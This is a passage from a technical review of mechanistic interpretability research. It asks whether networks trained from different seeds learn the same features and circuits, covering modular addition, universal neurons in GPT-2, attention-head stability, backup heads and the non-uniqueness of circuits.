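A prime modulus has no factors to use, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together, but not at the same position, on the circle for a given frequency. In the example with $k=1$ and $k=5$, the candidates with positive scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for $k=1$, and 0, 2, 4, 7 and 9 for $k=5$. Only 0, 2 and 4 are in both sets, and 2 has the highest total score. On this account, a network picks a few frequencies more or less at random and combines their approximate cosets to narrow down the answer.

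McCracken and colleagues trained plain networks and transformers with one to four layers, including the Clock and Pizza designs. The main evidence is that the input to each first-layer unit can be approximated by a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ with the same frequency. Over a wide range of training settings, they could replace the units with these approximations without losing any accuracy. In transformers, the approximations for later layers also needed waves in $a+b$.

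They also predicted how many frequencies a network needs. If $m$ frequencies are chosen at random, then with probability at least $\rho$ the correct answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For a modulus of $n=59$, with $\rho=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the right-hand side is 3.3, so four frequencies are enough. For a modulus of 3,481, which is 59 squared, seven are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

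Plain networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings are an exception. The number of frequencies they learn is about half the modulus, such as 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding trainable embeddings or another layer cuts the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, and they acknowledge that the networks might be learning something different that everyone has missed.

### A shared disc

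According to the May paper, Clock and Pizza circuits might be different ways of carrying out the same plan. In December, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* and argued that the two circuits compute in the same way.

Their argument starts from the waves in the first layer. Let $x$ and $y$ be the angles of $a$ and $b$ on the circle, and suppose that a unit shifts both waves by the same amount $\phi$. Its input is then

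$$\cos(x+\phi)+\cos(y+\phi)=(\cos x+\cos y)\cos\phi-(\sin x+\sin y)\sin\phi$$

The two brackets are the coordinates of the midpoint, multiplied by 2. Even a thousand such units with different shifts therefore encode only the midpoint, and the possible midpoints fill a disc, as in the Pizza method. If the shifts for $a$ and $b$ are unrelated, the units encode both positions on the circle separately, and the possible pairs of positions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A Clock, which keeps only the sum of the angles, can't arise in this layer under either assumption.

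Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, labeled Clock and Pizza. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of first-layer units with the same frequency, and the points formed a disc. In a plain network that received the two embeddings side by side, the variation was spread evenly over four directions, as in a torus.

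They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each unit most. With equal shifts, the two numbers in the pair should be the same. This was true or nearly true of most units in both transformer designs. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distance between the two designs' distributions of these pairs was 0.024. Both distributions were at least 0.097 from that of a plain network that adds the embeddings. The small difference between the transformers was still statistically significant.

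### Agreement in the networks or in the description

Like weak universality, a unifying account is informative only if some networks could have failed to fit it.

The waves meet this standard. The task doesn't require a unit to use a single frequency, and a unit could respond to an arbitrary set of numbers instead. First-layer units still each use a single frequency across architectures, depths and seeds, so the agreement is real. The obvious place to look for exceptions is in the networks without circles that Zhong and colleagues mention.

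Approximate cosets add much less. A unit whose input is a wave is active on a stretch of neighboring numbers on the circle, which makes that stretch an approximate coset by definition. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any wave satisfies their theorem and that the proof is simple because the definition is so powerful. The definition also sets no useful limit on the stretch's length.

The same applies to their claim that modular addition and S5 share one kind of solution. Every exact coset counts as an approximate one, so the coset units of Stander and colleagues fit the claim automatically. Predicting what networks learn on groups that nobody has examined yet would be more informative. McCracken and colleagues propose this test and say that a main limitation of their work is the lack of results on groups between these two extremes.

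The shared disc is a stronger finding because the measurement could have shown a torus in one of the transformers, as it did in the plain network. The finding corrects the Clock account of the first layer. It is still consistent with the differences in output that Zhong and colleagues measured, since two networks can start from the same disc and process it differently in later steps.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues weaken their case when they also count the torus as the same kind of solution. They argue that the disc is a projection of the torus, and suggest that universality may mean learning either one common shape or a projection of it. But a projection can lose information needed for addition. On a clock face, 4 + 10 is 2 and 5 + 11 is 4. The torus keeps these pairs apart, but the disc puts both at its center. One could also project the torus onto the circle for $a$ alone, which can't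 be used to add because it contains nothing about $b$. Unless they specify which projections count, their claim excludes very little.

Ignoring which frequencies a network uses is easier to justify when the modulus is prime, because the task is then symmetric between them. But a researcher who wants to change a particular network still has to know its frequencies. In the transformers of Chughtai and colleagues, ablating frequency 16 would remove a main feature from the seed 1 network and should do almost nothing to the seed 4 network.

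The December study also does not rule out Clocks in other networks. Its statistics on individual units come from networks with one hidden layer and a modulus of 59, trained with one group of settings for each design. Zhong and colleagues had reported that the algorithm a network learns changes with its width and the strength of its attention.

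## Language models retrained from new seeds, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can list the features a network might learn for modular addition before they look inside it, but they have no such list for ordinary text. To find out how much language models vary, they instead train the same model several times and look for the parts of one copy in the others.

Most developers publish a model trained from only one seed, so much of this work relies on two sets of small models. In 2021, Karamcheti and colleagues trained GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium from five seeds each. In 2025, van der Wal and colleagues released the PolyPythias, fifty training runs that include nine seeds for each of several sizes of Pythia.

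There is less evidence from larger models. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a conference talk by Smith, Reddy and Schwab, describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters and variants that differ only in starting weights, data order or data selection. The variants gave different probabilities for the next word, but these became more alike as training went on. Despite the title, this is a comparison of outputs, and models with different mechanisms can produce similar outputs.

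### Neurons that recur in every seed

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared the feed-forward neurons of the five GPT-2 seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in each of the others.

With almost 100,000 candidates in the medium-sized model, some neurons will match fairly well by luck. Gurnee and colleagues therefore mixed the neurons within each layer of the other model at random, roughly as a rotation would, and searched for the best match again. The mixed layer holds the same information, but its individual units no longer have any special role. For neuron $i$, the excess correlation is

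$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

where $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is its correlation with mixed unit $j$, and the sum covers the four other models. If the best real match averages 0.8 and the best mixed one 0.2, the excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and acknowledge that no principle dictates this threshold.

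In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (just over 1%) passed the test for universality. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is only slightly larger than GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters.

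A neuron's best match in the most similar model correlated on average only 0.05 higher than its best match in the least similar one. A neuron that has a close counterpart in one seed therefore usually has one in all of them, so the average probably doesn't hide two families of seeds, each with its own shared neurons.

The models may also share some of what the other 99% of their neurons represent. As in the AlexNet comparison, one network may spread a feature over several neurons where another uses a single neuron. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, and two models can combine the same things differently. The universal neurons tend to activate rarely but strongly, as expected of neurons that represent a single feature.

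### What universal neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into a few families:

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Word | Active on one particular word or piece of a word |
| Letter | Active on a single letter and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it |
| Previous token | Active when the token before contains a comma |
| Position | Active at certain distances from the start of the text |
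| Syntax | Active on plurals, negation or a verb form |
| Topic | Active in medical abstracts, or on places in Canada |

Word neurons were the most common family and appeared mainly in the first two layers. Letter neurons covered 18 of the 26 English letters. Most of these neurons respond to simple features of the text, like the curves and edges that recur in image networks.

The table describes what activates the neurons, but Gurnee and colleagues also examined the neurons' output weights to see what effect they have. Some neurons in later layers raise the scores of a related group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Others lower the scores of a group, such as tokens with an opening parenthesis. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise scores became more common from about halfway through the network, and neurons that lower scores outnumbered them at the very end.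 Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. The seeds therefore have very similar numbers of each type of neuron at each depth, even though few individual neurons match.

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had large output weights but hardly changed the order of the candidates for the next token. It appears to control how confident the model is. The final normalization step divides the residual stream by its overall size, so a neuron that adds a large amount in an otherwise unused direction shrinks everything else. If two candidates have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 0.88. Halving the scores to 2 and 1 lowers that probability to 0.73. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron at higher values, the predictions became less certain, as expected. They found a similar neuron in GPT-2 small.

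Other neurons switch attention heads off by pushing their attention toward a marker at the start of the text. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. It often goes to this marker, from which heads copy very little. For the median head in GPT-2 medium, the output from the marker was 19.4 times smaller than from other tokens.

### How long universal neurons last

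Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search on the five small models at three points in training, using five million tokens of text:

| Training steps | Neurons with an excess above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At every threshold, the first checkpoint already had most of the final number of universal neurons. More than 80% of the universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, with persistence above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the middle ones. But the first checkpoint came a quarter of the way through training, so the study shows that universal neurons persist but doesn't show when they form. The share of neurons that count as universal also depends much more on the threshold than on the amount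 of training, so a figure such as 5% means little without the threshold used.

Nandan and colleagues also found that ablating the universal neurons changed the models' predictions considerably, with the greatest effect in the first layer. Ablating all the others reportedly had a minimal effect, which is hard to believe because they make up about 95% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers. Comparing equally large groups of universal and other neurons, matched by layer and activity, would better test whether universal neurons are unusually important.

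### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Neurons with matching activity are only one kind of correspondence, and Trott (2025) proposes five in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. He takes inspiration from neurophysiology, where researchers generalize about cell types even though individual animals differ, and cites the simulations by Prinz and colleagues as evidence of those differences.

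| Axis | Question | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Do the components do the same job? | Heads that meet the definition appear in models of many sizes |
| Position | Are they in the same layer, or at the same relative depth? | They tend to occur at similar relative depths |
| Development | Do they appear at the same point in training? | They follow similar trajectories |
| Relation | Do they interact with other components in the same way? | They work with previous-token heads |
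| Configuration | Do they occupy the same region of weight space or activation space? | Trott makes no claim |

Trott considers a match in function the minimum standard for saying two circuits are the same. Matches on the other axes make the claim more convincing, and mismatches can still be informative. For instance, two models may develop the same circuit at different times because one is larger.

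Models can disagree more easily on some axes than on others. The usual description of an induction circuit already includes a previous-token head, so agreement on that relation, unlike agreement on timing or position, follows partly from how researchers define the circuit.

### Previous-token heads agree on when, but not where

Trott tested two of the axes on previous-token heads. He used the nine seeds of Pythia at four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and ran ten stories of about 1,000 words through each model at 16 checkpoints. For each head, he calculated the average share of attention that went to the preceding token, then tracked the highest score in each model through training.

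In all four model sizes, this score rose sharply around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in Pythia at about the same step, which makes sense because an induction circuit needs a previous-token head. The training curves correlated on average at 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between models of different sizes.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since any two curves that stay low and then rise will correlate strongly. If one curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the 12th of 16 checkpoints and another at the 13th, they correlate at 0.86. The correlation of 0.99 still shows that seeds of one size develop on almost the same schedule. The correlation of 0.95 is compatible with the differences that Trott found between sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, and the score rose more steeply and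 peaked higher. The peak may be higher simply because a larger model has more heads and the measure uses only the highest-scoring one.

The location of previous-token heads varied more than their timing. In the smallest Pythia model, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Their relative depth was also inconsistent across model sizes, though attention to the previous token tended to peak in the middle layers. A researcher who knows when the head forms in one seed can therefore predict quite well when it will form in another, but still has to search for its location.

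This result fits weak universality. It concerns one of the simplest things an attention head can do, in models that share an architecture and training data. Trott chose an easy case because he reasoned that if findings can't be generalized here, there is little hope for more complex circuits. He notes that he measured where the heads attend and did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions.

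### Matching the heads of 1,210 models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all of a model's attention heads across seeds, regardless of function. They note that earlier multi-seed studies, including the PolyPythias, mostly compared performance or tested for specific linguistic features.

Bali and colleagues trained models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with and without feed-forward layers, and with two training methods. They trained each of the 24 combinations from 50 seeds on two billion tokens. They also trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, with each method from five seeds on nine billion tokens. They count each combination of design and training method as an architecture, which gives 26 architectures and 1,210 models.

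Attention patterns are convenient to compare because they need no alignment of activation space. On a given text, a head's pattern is a table with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token that receives attention. The tokens are the same in every model, so the entries of two tables correspond directly. Only the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. To score a head, Bali and colleagues did the following:

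1. They ran all the models on the same 100 short texts and recorded the attention tables.
2. They calculated the cosine similarity between the head's table and the table of each head in the same layer of another seed.
3. They averaged the similarities over the texts and kept the head with the highest average.
4. They averaged this best score over all the other seeds.

For a head $h$ in model $m$, with $N$ seeds and a set $\mathcal P$ of texts, the stability is

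$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\cos\big(A_h(p),A_{h'}(p)\big)$$

where $A_h(p)$ is the head's attention table for text $p$, written out as one long list, and $h'$ runs over the heads in the same layer of model $n$.

In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again toward the output. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was generally around the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider than in shallow models.

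When Bali and colleagues let each head match a head in any layer of the other model, the scores rose only slightly and most of the best matches were still in the same layer, so movement between layers doesn't explain the dip. Heads from the middle layers found matches in neighboring layers more often than other heads did. Trott found a similar but stronger pattern for previous-token heads.

### How to read a score of 0.70

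A cosine of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline for this reason, but the stability score has none. Consider one head that attends only to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. For a text of $n$ tokens, the cosine of their tables is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\Big)}$$

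which is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50. The score is high for short texts because the earliest tokens have few others to attend to, so all heads look alike there. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the texts from five to 50 tokens, and suggest that longer texts bring out more differences between seeds. Part of the fall is probably just a lower level of agreement by chance.

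The texts in the main set were about 15 to 80 tokens long, and the same two heads would score between about 0.47 and 0.25 on texts of those lengths. An average of 0.70 therefore probably reflects some real similarity, but the score alone doesn't show how much.

A score near 1.0 can also overstate how much two seeds share, because the method can match several heads to the same partner. If all eight heads in one layer attended to the previous token, each would score 1.0 even if the other model had only one such head. Bali and colleagues found that heads within a layer resembled each other most in the early and late layers and least in the middle. Some of the stability in the early and late layers may therefore be redundancy within a layer, while the middle heads are harder to match because they are more specialized.

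### Weight decay and the size of the weights

Bali and colleagues found that less stable layers tended to have larger query weights, which help determine which tokens an attention head attends to. The correlation between stability and query weight size was negative in all 18 architectures with at least four layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96, and each value comes from only four to 12 layers.

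They therefore compared Adam, a standard training method, with AdamW, a version that adds weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. With AdamW, the heads became clearly more stable in the models with 8 and 12 layers and in all the models without feed-forward layers, but only slightly more stable in shallow models with feed-forward layers. The models predicted text about equally well with either method. The recurrent networks of Huang and colleagues had also become more alike when training penalized large weights.

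If weight decay really makes models trained from different seeds learn the same heads, developers could make circuits more reproducible with almost no extra effort. But smaller weights can raise the similarity score without making the heads' functions more similar. Suppose two heads divide their attention between two tokens, and each gives a different token the higher attention score, by a margin of 1. Their attention weights are (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73), with a cosine similarity of 0.65. If the query weights triple, the margin grows to 3, the attention weights become (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), and the cosine similarity falls to 0.10, although each head still attends most to the same token as before. Comparing which token each head attends to most would help show whether weight decay makes the heads' functions more similar or only raises the similarity score.

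### What an attention pattern leaves out

An attention pattern shows which positions a head reads from, but not what it copies from them or what later layers do with the result. What a head copies depends on its output-value matrices. One previous-token head might copy the identity of the word before, as an induction circuit requires, while another copies only whether that word was a comma. Their attention patterns could be identical, but replacing the first head with the second would stop the induction circuit from working.

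Heads that are mostly inactive can also inflate similarity scores. Suppose that two heads read a text of 40 tokens. At 36 positions both are inactive and attend only to the first token, and at the other four they attend to completely different tokens. Their cosine similarity is 36/40, or 0.90, even though their attention never matches when they are active. Gurnee and colleagues found that heads are often inactive in this way, so some high scores may mainly reflect shared inactivity.

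Different attention patterns can also serve the same function. One model may use a single head for a function that another model splits between two, so neither of those two heads has a close match in the first model. Low stability shows that the attention patterns differ, but not that the models compute different things.

Bali and colleagues tested what the heads contribute by ablating each one and comparing the resulting damage with the head's stability. Within a layer, the correlations were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative in deeper layers, which means that the less stable heads there mattered somewhat more. If this holds up, circuits would be harder to reuse, because the parts that matter would be the hardest to find again. The researchers did not ablate matched heads in two models to see whether the effects were the same.

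In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) started instead from each head's effect on predictions. They made small changes to each head's weights and checked whether the changes that made the whole model worse also made a particular token less probable. If so, the head supports that prediction. If those changes made the token more probable, the head works against it. This gives every token in a text 16 numbers, one for each head in their small two-layer model. An algorithm then placed tokens with similar numbers close together on a map. The distances don't depend on the order of the heads, so the maps of different seeds can be compared without matching any heads.

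In all four seeds, the same kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and repeated pairs, tended to appear in the same parts of the map. The maps also developed similarly during training. This is evidence that the seeds learned similar functions, but only at a coarse level. In the seed studied most closely, a single direction accounted for about 95% of the variation at the end of training, and it mainly separated tokens that most heads support from tokens that most heads work against. The agreement may therefore reflect which tokens are easy to predict more than how functions are divided among the heads. The model also had only three million parameters and no feed-forward layers.

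### A steadier residual stream

If the heads vary while the outputs stay similar, the variation has to cancel out somewhere. Bali and colleagues looked for this in the residual stream, comparing its activations across seeds with CKA at each layer. The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it, and the training method made no major difference.

This is plausible, because later layers read only the total of what the heads write. Two heads that write 3 and 1 have the same effect on the stream as two that write 2 and 2. But the comparison doesn't show how much steadier the stream is, because the heads' scores are cosines of attention tables and the stream's are CKA values, which are on a different scale. CKA also ignores rotation and gives most weight to directions with high variance.

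Another advantage of the stream is that it begins with a stored list of numbers for each token, so places in the text with the same token start out alike in every seed, even before training. As with the vision models, scores for untrained copies would show how much of the agreement comes from learning.

### Rotating one seed onto another

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the single-author preprint mentioned earlier, makes a stronger claim about the residual stream. It proposes that separately trained transformers have nearly the same activations, except that each seed's activation space is randomly rotated. The evidence comes from a toy model with about 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets match, and the nine seeds of Pythia-70m. The preprint leaves tests on much larger models to future work.

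The experiment uses a sparse autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder reads a model's activations and determines which features are active, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from those features. The preprint trained an autoencoder on one seed and applied it to another. It then recorded both seeds' activations on the same text, as matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ with a row for each token, and found the rotation that brings them closest together:

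$$R=\arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\lVert A_2R-A_1\rVert_F$$

After rotating the second seed's activations by $R$, it applied the same autoencoder again. These are the results for Pythia-70m, as ranges over seven places in the network:

| Measure | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the rebuilt activations (1 = perfect, 0 = no better than always giving the average) | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
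| Average correlation of a feature's activity in the two seeds | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The fitted rotations were as large as random ones. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the distance from the identity, $\lVert R-I\rVert_F$, should be about $\sqrt{2\times 512}=32$, and the measured average was 31.99. The rotations were also far from any reordering of the coordinates. A feature's direction in one seed is therefore useless in another without the fitted rotation.

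A control experiment on the toy model undermines the first row of the table as evidence that the seeds share their features. Random noise with the same average and covariances as the real activations, but no features, gave a quality of 0.94 to 0.98. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations well if their overall shape is right. The rotation aligns this shape and, like CKA, mostly follows the directions with high variance.

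The other rows are more informative because they measure whether the same feature is active on the same text. Rotation clearly helps, but in most places in the network fewer than half of the features reach a correlation of 0.5, so rotation seems to account for only part of the difference between seeds. The preprint describes the rest as a small second-order effect, but a correlation of 0.25 to 0.44 leaves too much unexplained for that.

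Another of its results doesn't fit the account. The preprint also describes training a separate autoencoder on each seed and comparing the decoder directions without rotating them. The average best match had a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation should scramble these directions too, and with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the best match for a random direction has a cosine of only about 0.16. The preprint attributes the result to decoders that agree while the encoders read from a rotated space, but this doesn't explain why the rotation would leave the decoders unchanged. Perhaps the autoencoders all began with the same random weights and stayed close to them. Until someone repeats the experiment with different starting weights, the high cosines are not good evidence of shared features.

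The preprint also tested single components in the toy model. It aligned the weights of one seed with those of four others as well as it could, then used the effect of ablating each component in the first seed to predict the effect in the others. Predictions and measurements correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, although the seeds' outputs were almost the same. These figures are rough because each model has only ten components, but they suggest that two networks can hold similar information in their streams while different components carry out the computation.

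### Matching features between different models

A rotation requires two activation spaces of the same size, so it can't map between models of different widths. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on each model and pairing up the features. In 2024, Lan and colleagues used autoencoders to compare different language models and, according to Nandan and colleagues, found that the features align significantly.

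How much a significant result means depends on the baseline. Features paired at random hardly correlate, so a method that searches for good pairs can beat this baseline even when the matches are loose. The best match that the same search finds in an untrained model is a harder baseline to beat, because it was also chosen from thousands of candidates. The untrained model also reveals similarities that come from the text alone, such as those between features that respond to a single common word.

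The comparison also needs an upper limit, which is how well two autoencoders trained on the same model match. In the study of Pythia and Mamba described earlier, two such autoencoders matched only slightly better than autoencoders trained on two Pythia seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) likewise reports that some features rarely reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder on one fixed model, although the group of directions they occupy does reappear. Some of the apparent disagreement between seeds therefore comes from training the autoencoders rather than from differences between the language models.

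## Several valid circuits in one trained model, 2022 to 2026

A single trained model can contain several mechanisms that perform the same task, and repeated searches of that model can return different circuits. Two models can therefore appear to differ even when their weights are identical. Comparisons between separately trained models often assume that each model has only one circuit for a task.

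### Backup heads

This problem already arose with one of the first detailed circuits found in a language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a pear to" with the indirect object, "Anna". Some attention heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others use this information to steer attention away from "Tom", and "name mover" heads attend to "Anna" and copy it to the output.

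When the researchers ablated the name movers, the model lost little of its preference for the right name, because other heads took over the copying, an effect researchers call self-repair. These backup heads had contributed much less while the name movers were working. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers.

Self-repair can hide how much a component matters. Suppose head A raises the score of "Anna" by 3, and head B adds nothing while A works but adds 2.5 when A is missing. Ablating A alone lowers the score by only 0.5 and ablating B alone doesn't change it, but ablating both lowers it by 3. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

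Self-repair happens within a single run of the model, with no change to the weights, whereas a crab's neurons regulate themselves slowly. A later head can respond at once because it reads the residual stream that the ablated head would have written to. Some apparent repair may occur without any head responding. If an ablation shrinks the stream's size from 10 to 8, the final normalization step divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream grows by 25%.

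Backup heads look more degenerate than redundant, because they have different weights from the name movers and behave differently in the intact model. The name movers are closer to being redundant with each other, since several copy the name at the same time, but they aren't identical. If the backups are degenerate, there should be prompts on which they fail and the name movers succeed.

It is also unclear whether the backup heads belong in the circuit. They are needed to explain what happens after an ablation, but can mostly be left out when explaining how the model normally completes the sentence.

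### Counting every explanation of a small network

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses plain networks small enough that researchers can list all the candidate explanations. These networks compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false.

In tests, neither of two common strategies for explaining a trained network gave a unique answer. The first strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behavior and then interpret it. Several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and one circuit could have several interpretations. The second is to start with a possible algorithm and look for activations that carry out its steps. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of its activation space.

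A network with four hidden units is enough to show how this happens. It has to output "true" when exactly one of its inputs, $x$ and $y$, is 1:

- unit 1 = ReLU(x − y)
- unit 2 = ReLU(y − x)
- unit 3 = ReLU(x + y)
- unit 4 = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- total = unit 1 + unit 2 + unit 3 − 2 × unit 4

The network answers "true" if the total is above 0.5.

| x, y | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
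| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 16 ways to keep or ablate the four units, six give the right answer for every input. The two smallest working circuits share no units. One uses units 1 and 2 to compute whether $x$ is 1 without $y$, or $y$ without $x$. The other uses units 3 and 4 to compute whether at least one input is 1, but not both.

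Ablation doesn't settle which of these is the network's real circuit, because whether a unit is necessary depends on which other units remain. Ablating unit 4 alone makes the network fail, since unit 3 then gives the wrong answer when both inputs are 1. But units 1 and 2 work perfectly on their own.

Even the circuit made of units 1 and 2 has more than one interpretation. One could say that the network answers "true" if at least one of the units is active, or that it answers "true" if exactly one of them is. The two units are never active together, so both descriptions fit every input.

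### Would stricter criteria help?

Stricter tests remove some of this ambiguity. If a researcher sets units 1 and 2 both to 1, their total is 2 and the answer is "true", which rules out the description "exactly one". But no input puts the network in this state, so it's debatable whether the result is evidence of how the network normally works.

Other criteria help less. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates. Requiring a circuit to match the exact total, instead of only the answer, leaves just the whole network, so the explanation is unique but no simpler than the network itself.

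Méloux, Maniu and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. For many purposes, it may be enough that it predicts the model's behavior and lets researchers change that behavior. This standard is reasonable for work on one model but less helpful for testing universality, because two research groups can each have a useful explanation and still not know whether their models work the same way.

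Changing how networks are trained might also reduce the number of valid circuits. In 2026, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* tested this on small networks with Boolean tasks. Methods that encourage sparse weights or activity were only weakly related to uniqueness. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. This is unsurprising, because if a task requires one unit of each of two types, a network with three of each has nine smallest circuits, and a network with ten of each has 100. Task complexity strongly predicted non-uniqueness. Simpler tasks reduced networks to a single causal pathway, although the circuits became increasingly redundant.

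Huang and colleagues had found that larger recurrent networks trained from different random seeds were more alike. That doesn't conflict with the result on the number of circuits within each network, because wide networks could all learn the same large collection of overlapping mechanisms.

### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

A language model can also contain very different circuits for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subnetworks that both have perfect accuracy on the indirect-object task but overlap by only 4.1%. Overlap is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits with 100 connections each would have about this overlap if they shared eight (8/192 ≈ 4.2%).

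The study also found a subnetwork with only three connections, in which no single connection was indispensable. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, such results arise naturally from superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions and its components take part in many functions.

However, perfect accuracy may be a low standard on this task, because a circuit can prefer "Anna" to "Tom" without matching the full model's probability for either name. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed that the published indirect-object circuit can fail systematically on some harmless variations of the input. Testing rival circuits on such variations might reveal differences between them, just as warming reveals differences between crabs with similar stomach rhythms. The low overlap shows that the usual tests don't identify a unique circuit, but the two subnetworks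 may still behave differently under other conditions.

### How the search adds variation

Most circuit searches rely on activation patching, which researchers also used to find Mamba's induction circuit. They copy one activation from a run on an altered prompt into a run on the normal prompt and measure how much the output changes. Doing this for every connection takes too long in large models, so faster methods estimate the change from the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a very small change in the activation.

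Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations, which can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the altered prompt moves a ReLU unit's input from −1 to 2, so its activation rises from 0 to 2. The gradient at −1 is 0, so EAP estimates a change of 0 × 3 = 0. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient along the path between the two prompts. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so EAP-IG estimates a change of 2/3 × 3 = 2, which is correct.

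In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much these steps contribute to differences between circuits. They first calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its average effect, and with the EAP estimates it often exceeded the average.

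A search keeps the connections with the highest average scores, so noise can determine which of two similarly scored connections it keeps. Suppose two connections have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, both with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is about 0.1. If the errors are independent, the weaker connection will score higher about 36% of the time.

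To test the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit again with each one. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, and the average overlap was 0.80.

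The search settings had an even larger effect in some cases. In one task, the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, six of seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. But two of these circuits, one with 28 connections and the other with 10, shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086.

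This is better evidence for several comparable circuits than the resampling results are. The circuits found by resampling disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average. On the indirect-object task, every circuit found in the same Llama model disagreed with it on at least 69% of prompts. Much of the measured variation is therefore between poor explanations. It shows that a single search is unreliable, but not that the model has many good explanations. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits vary.

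### Different inputs, different circuits, same function

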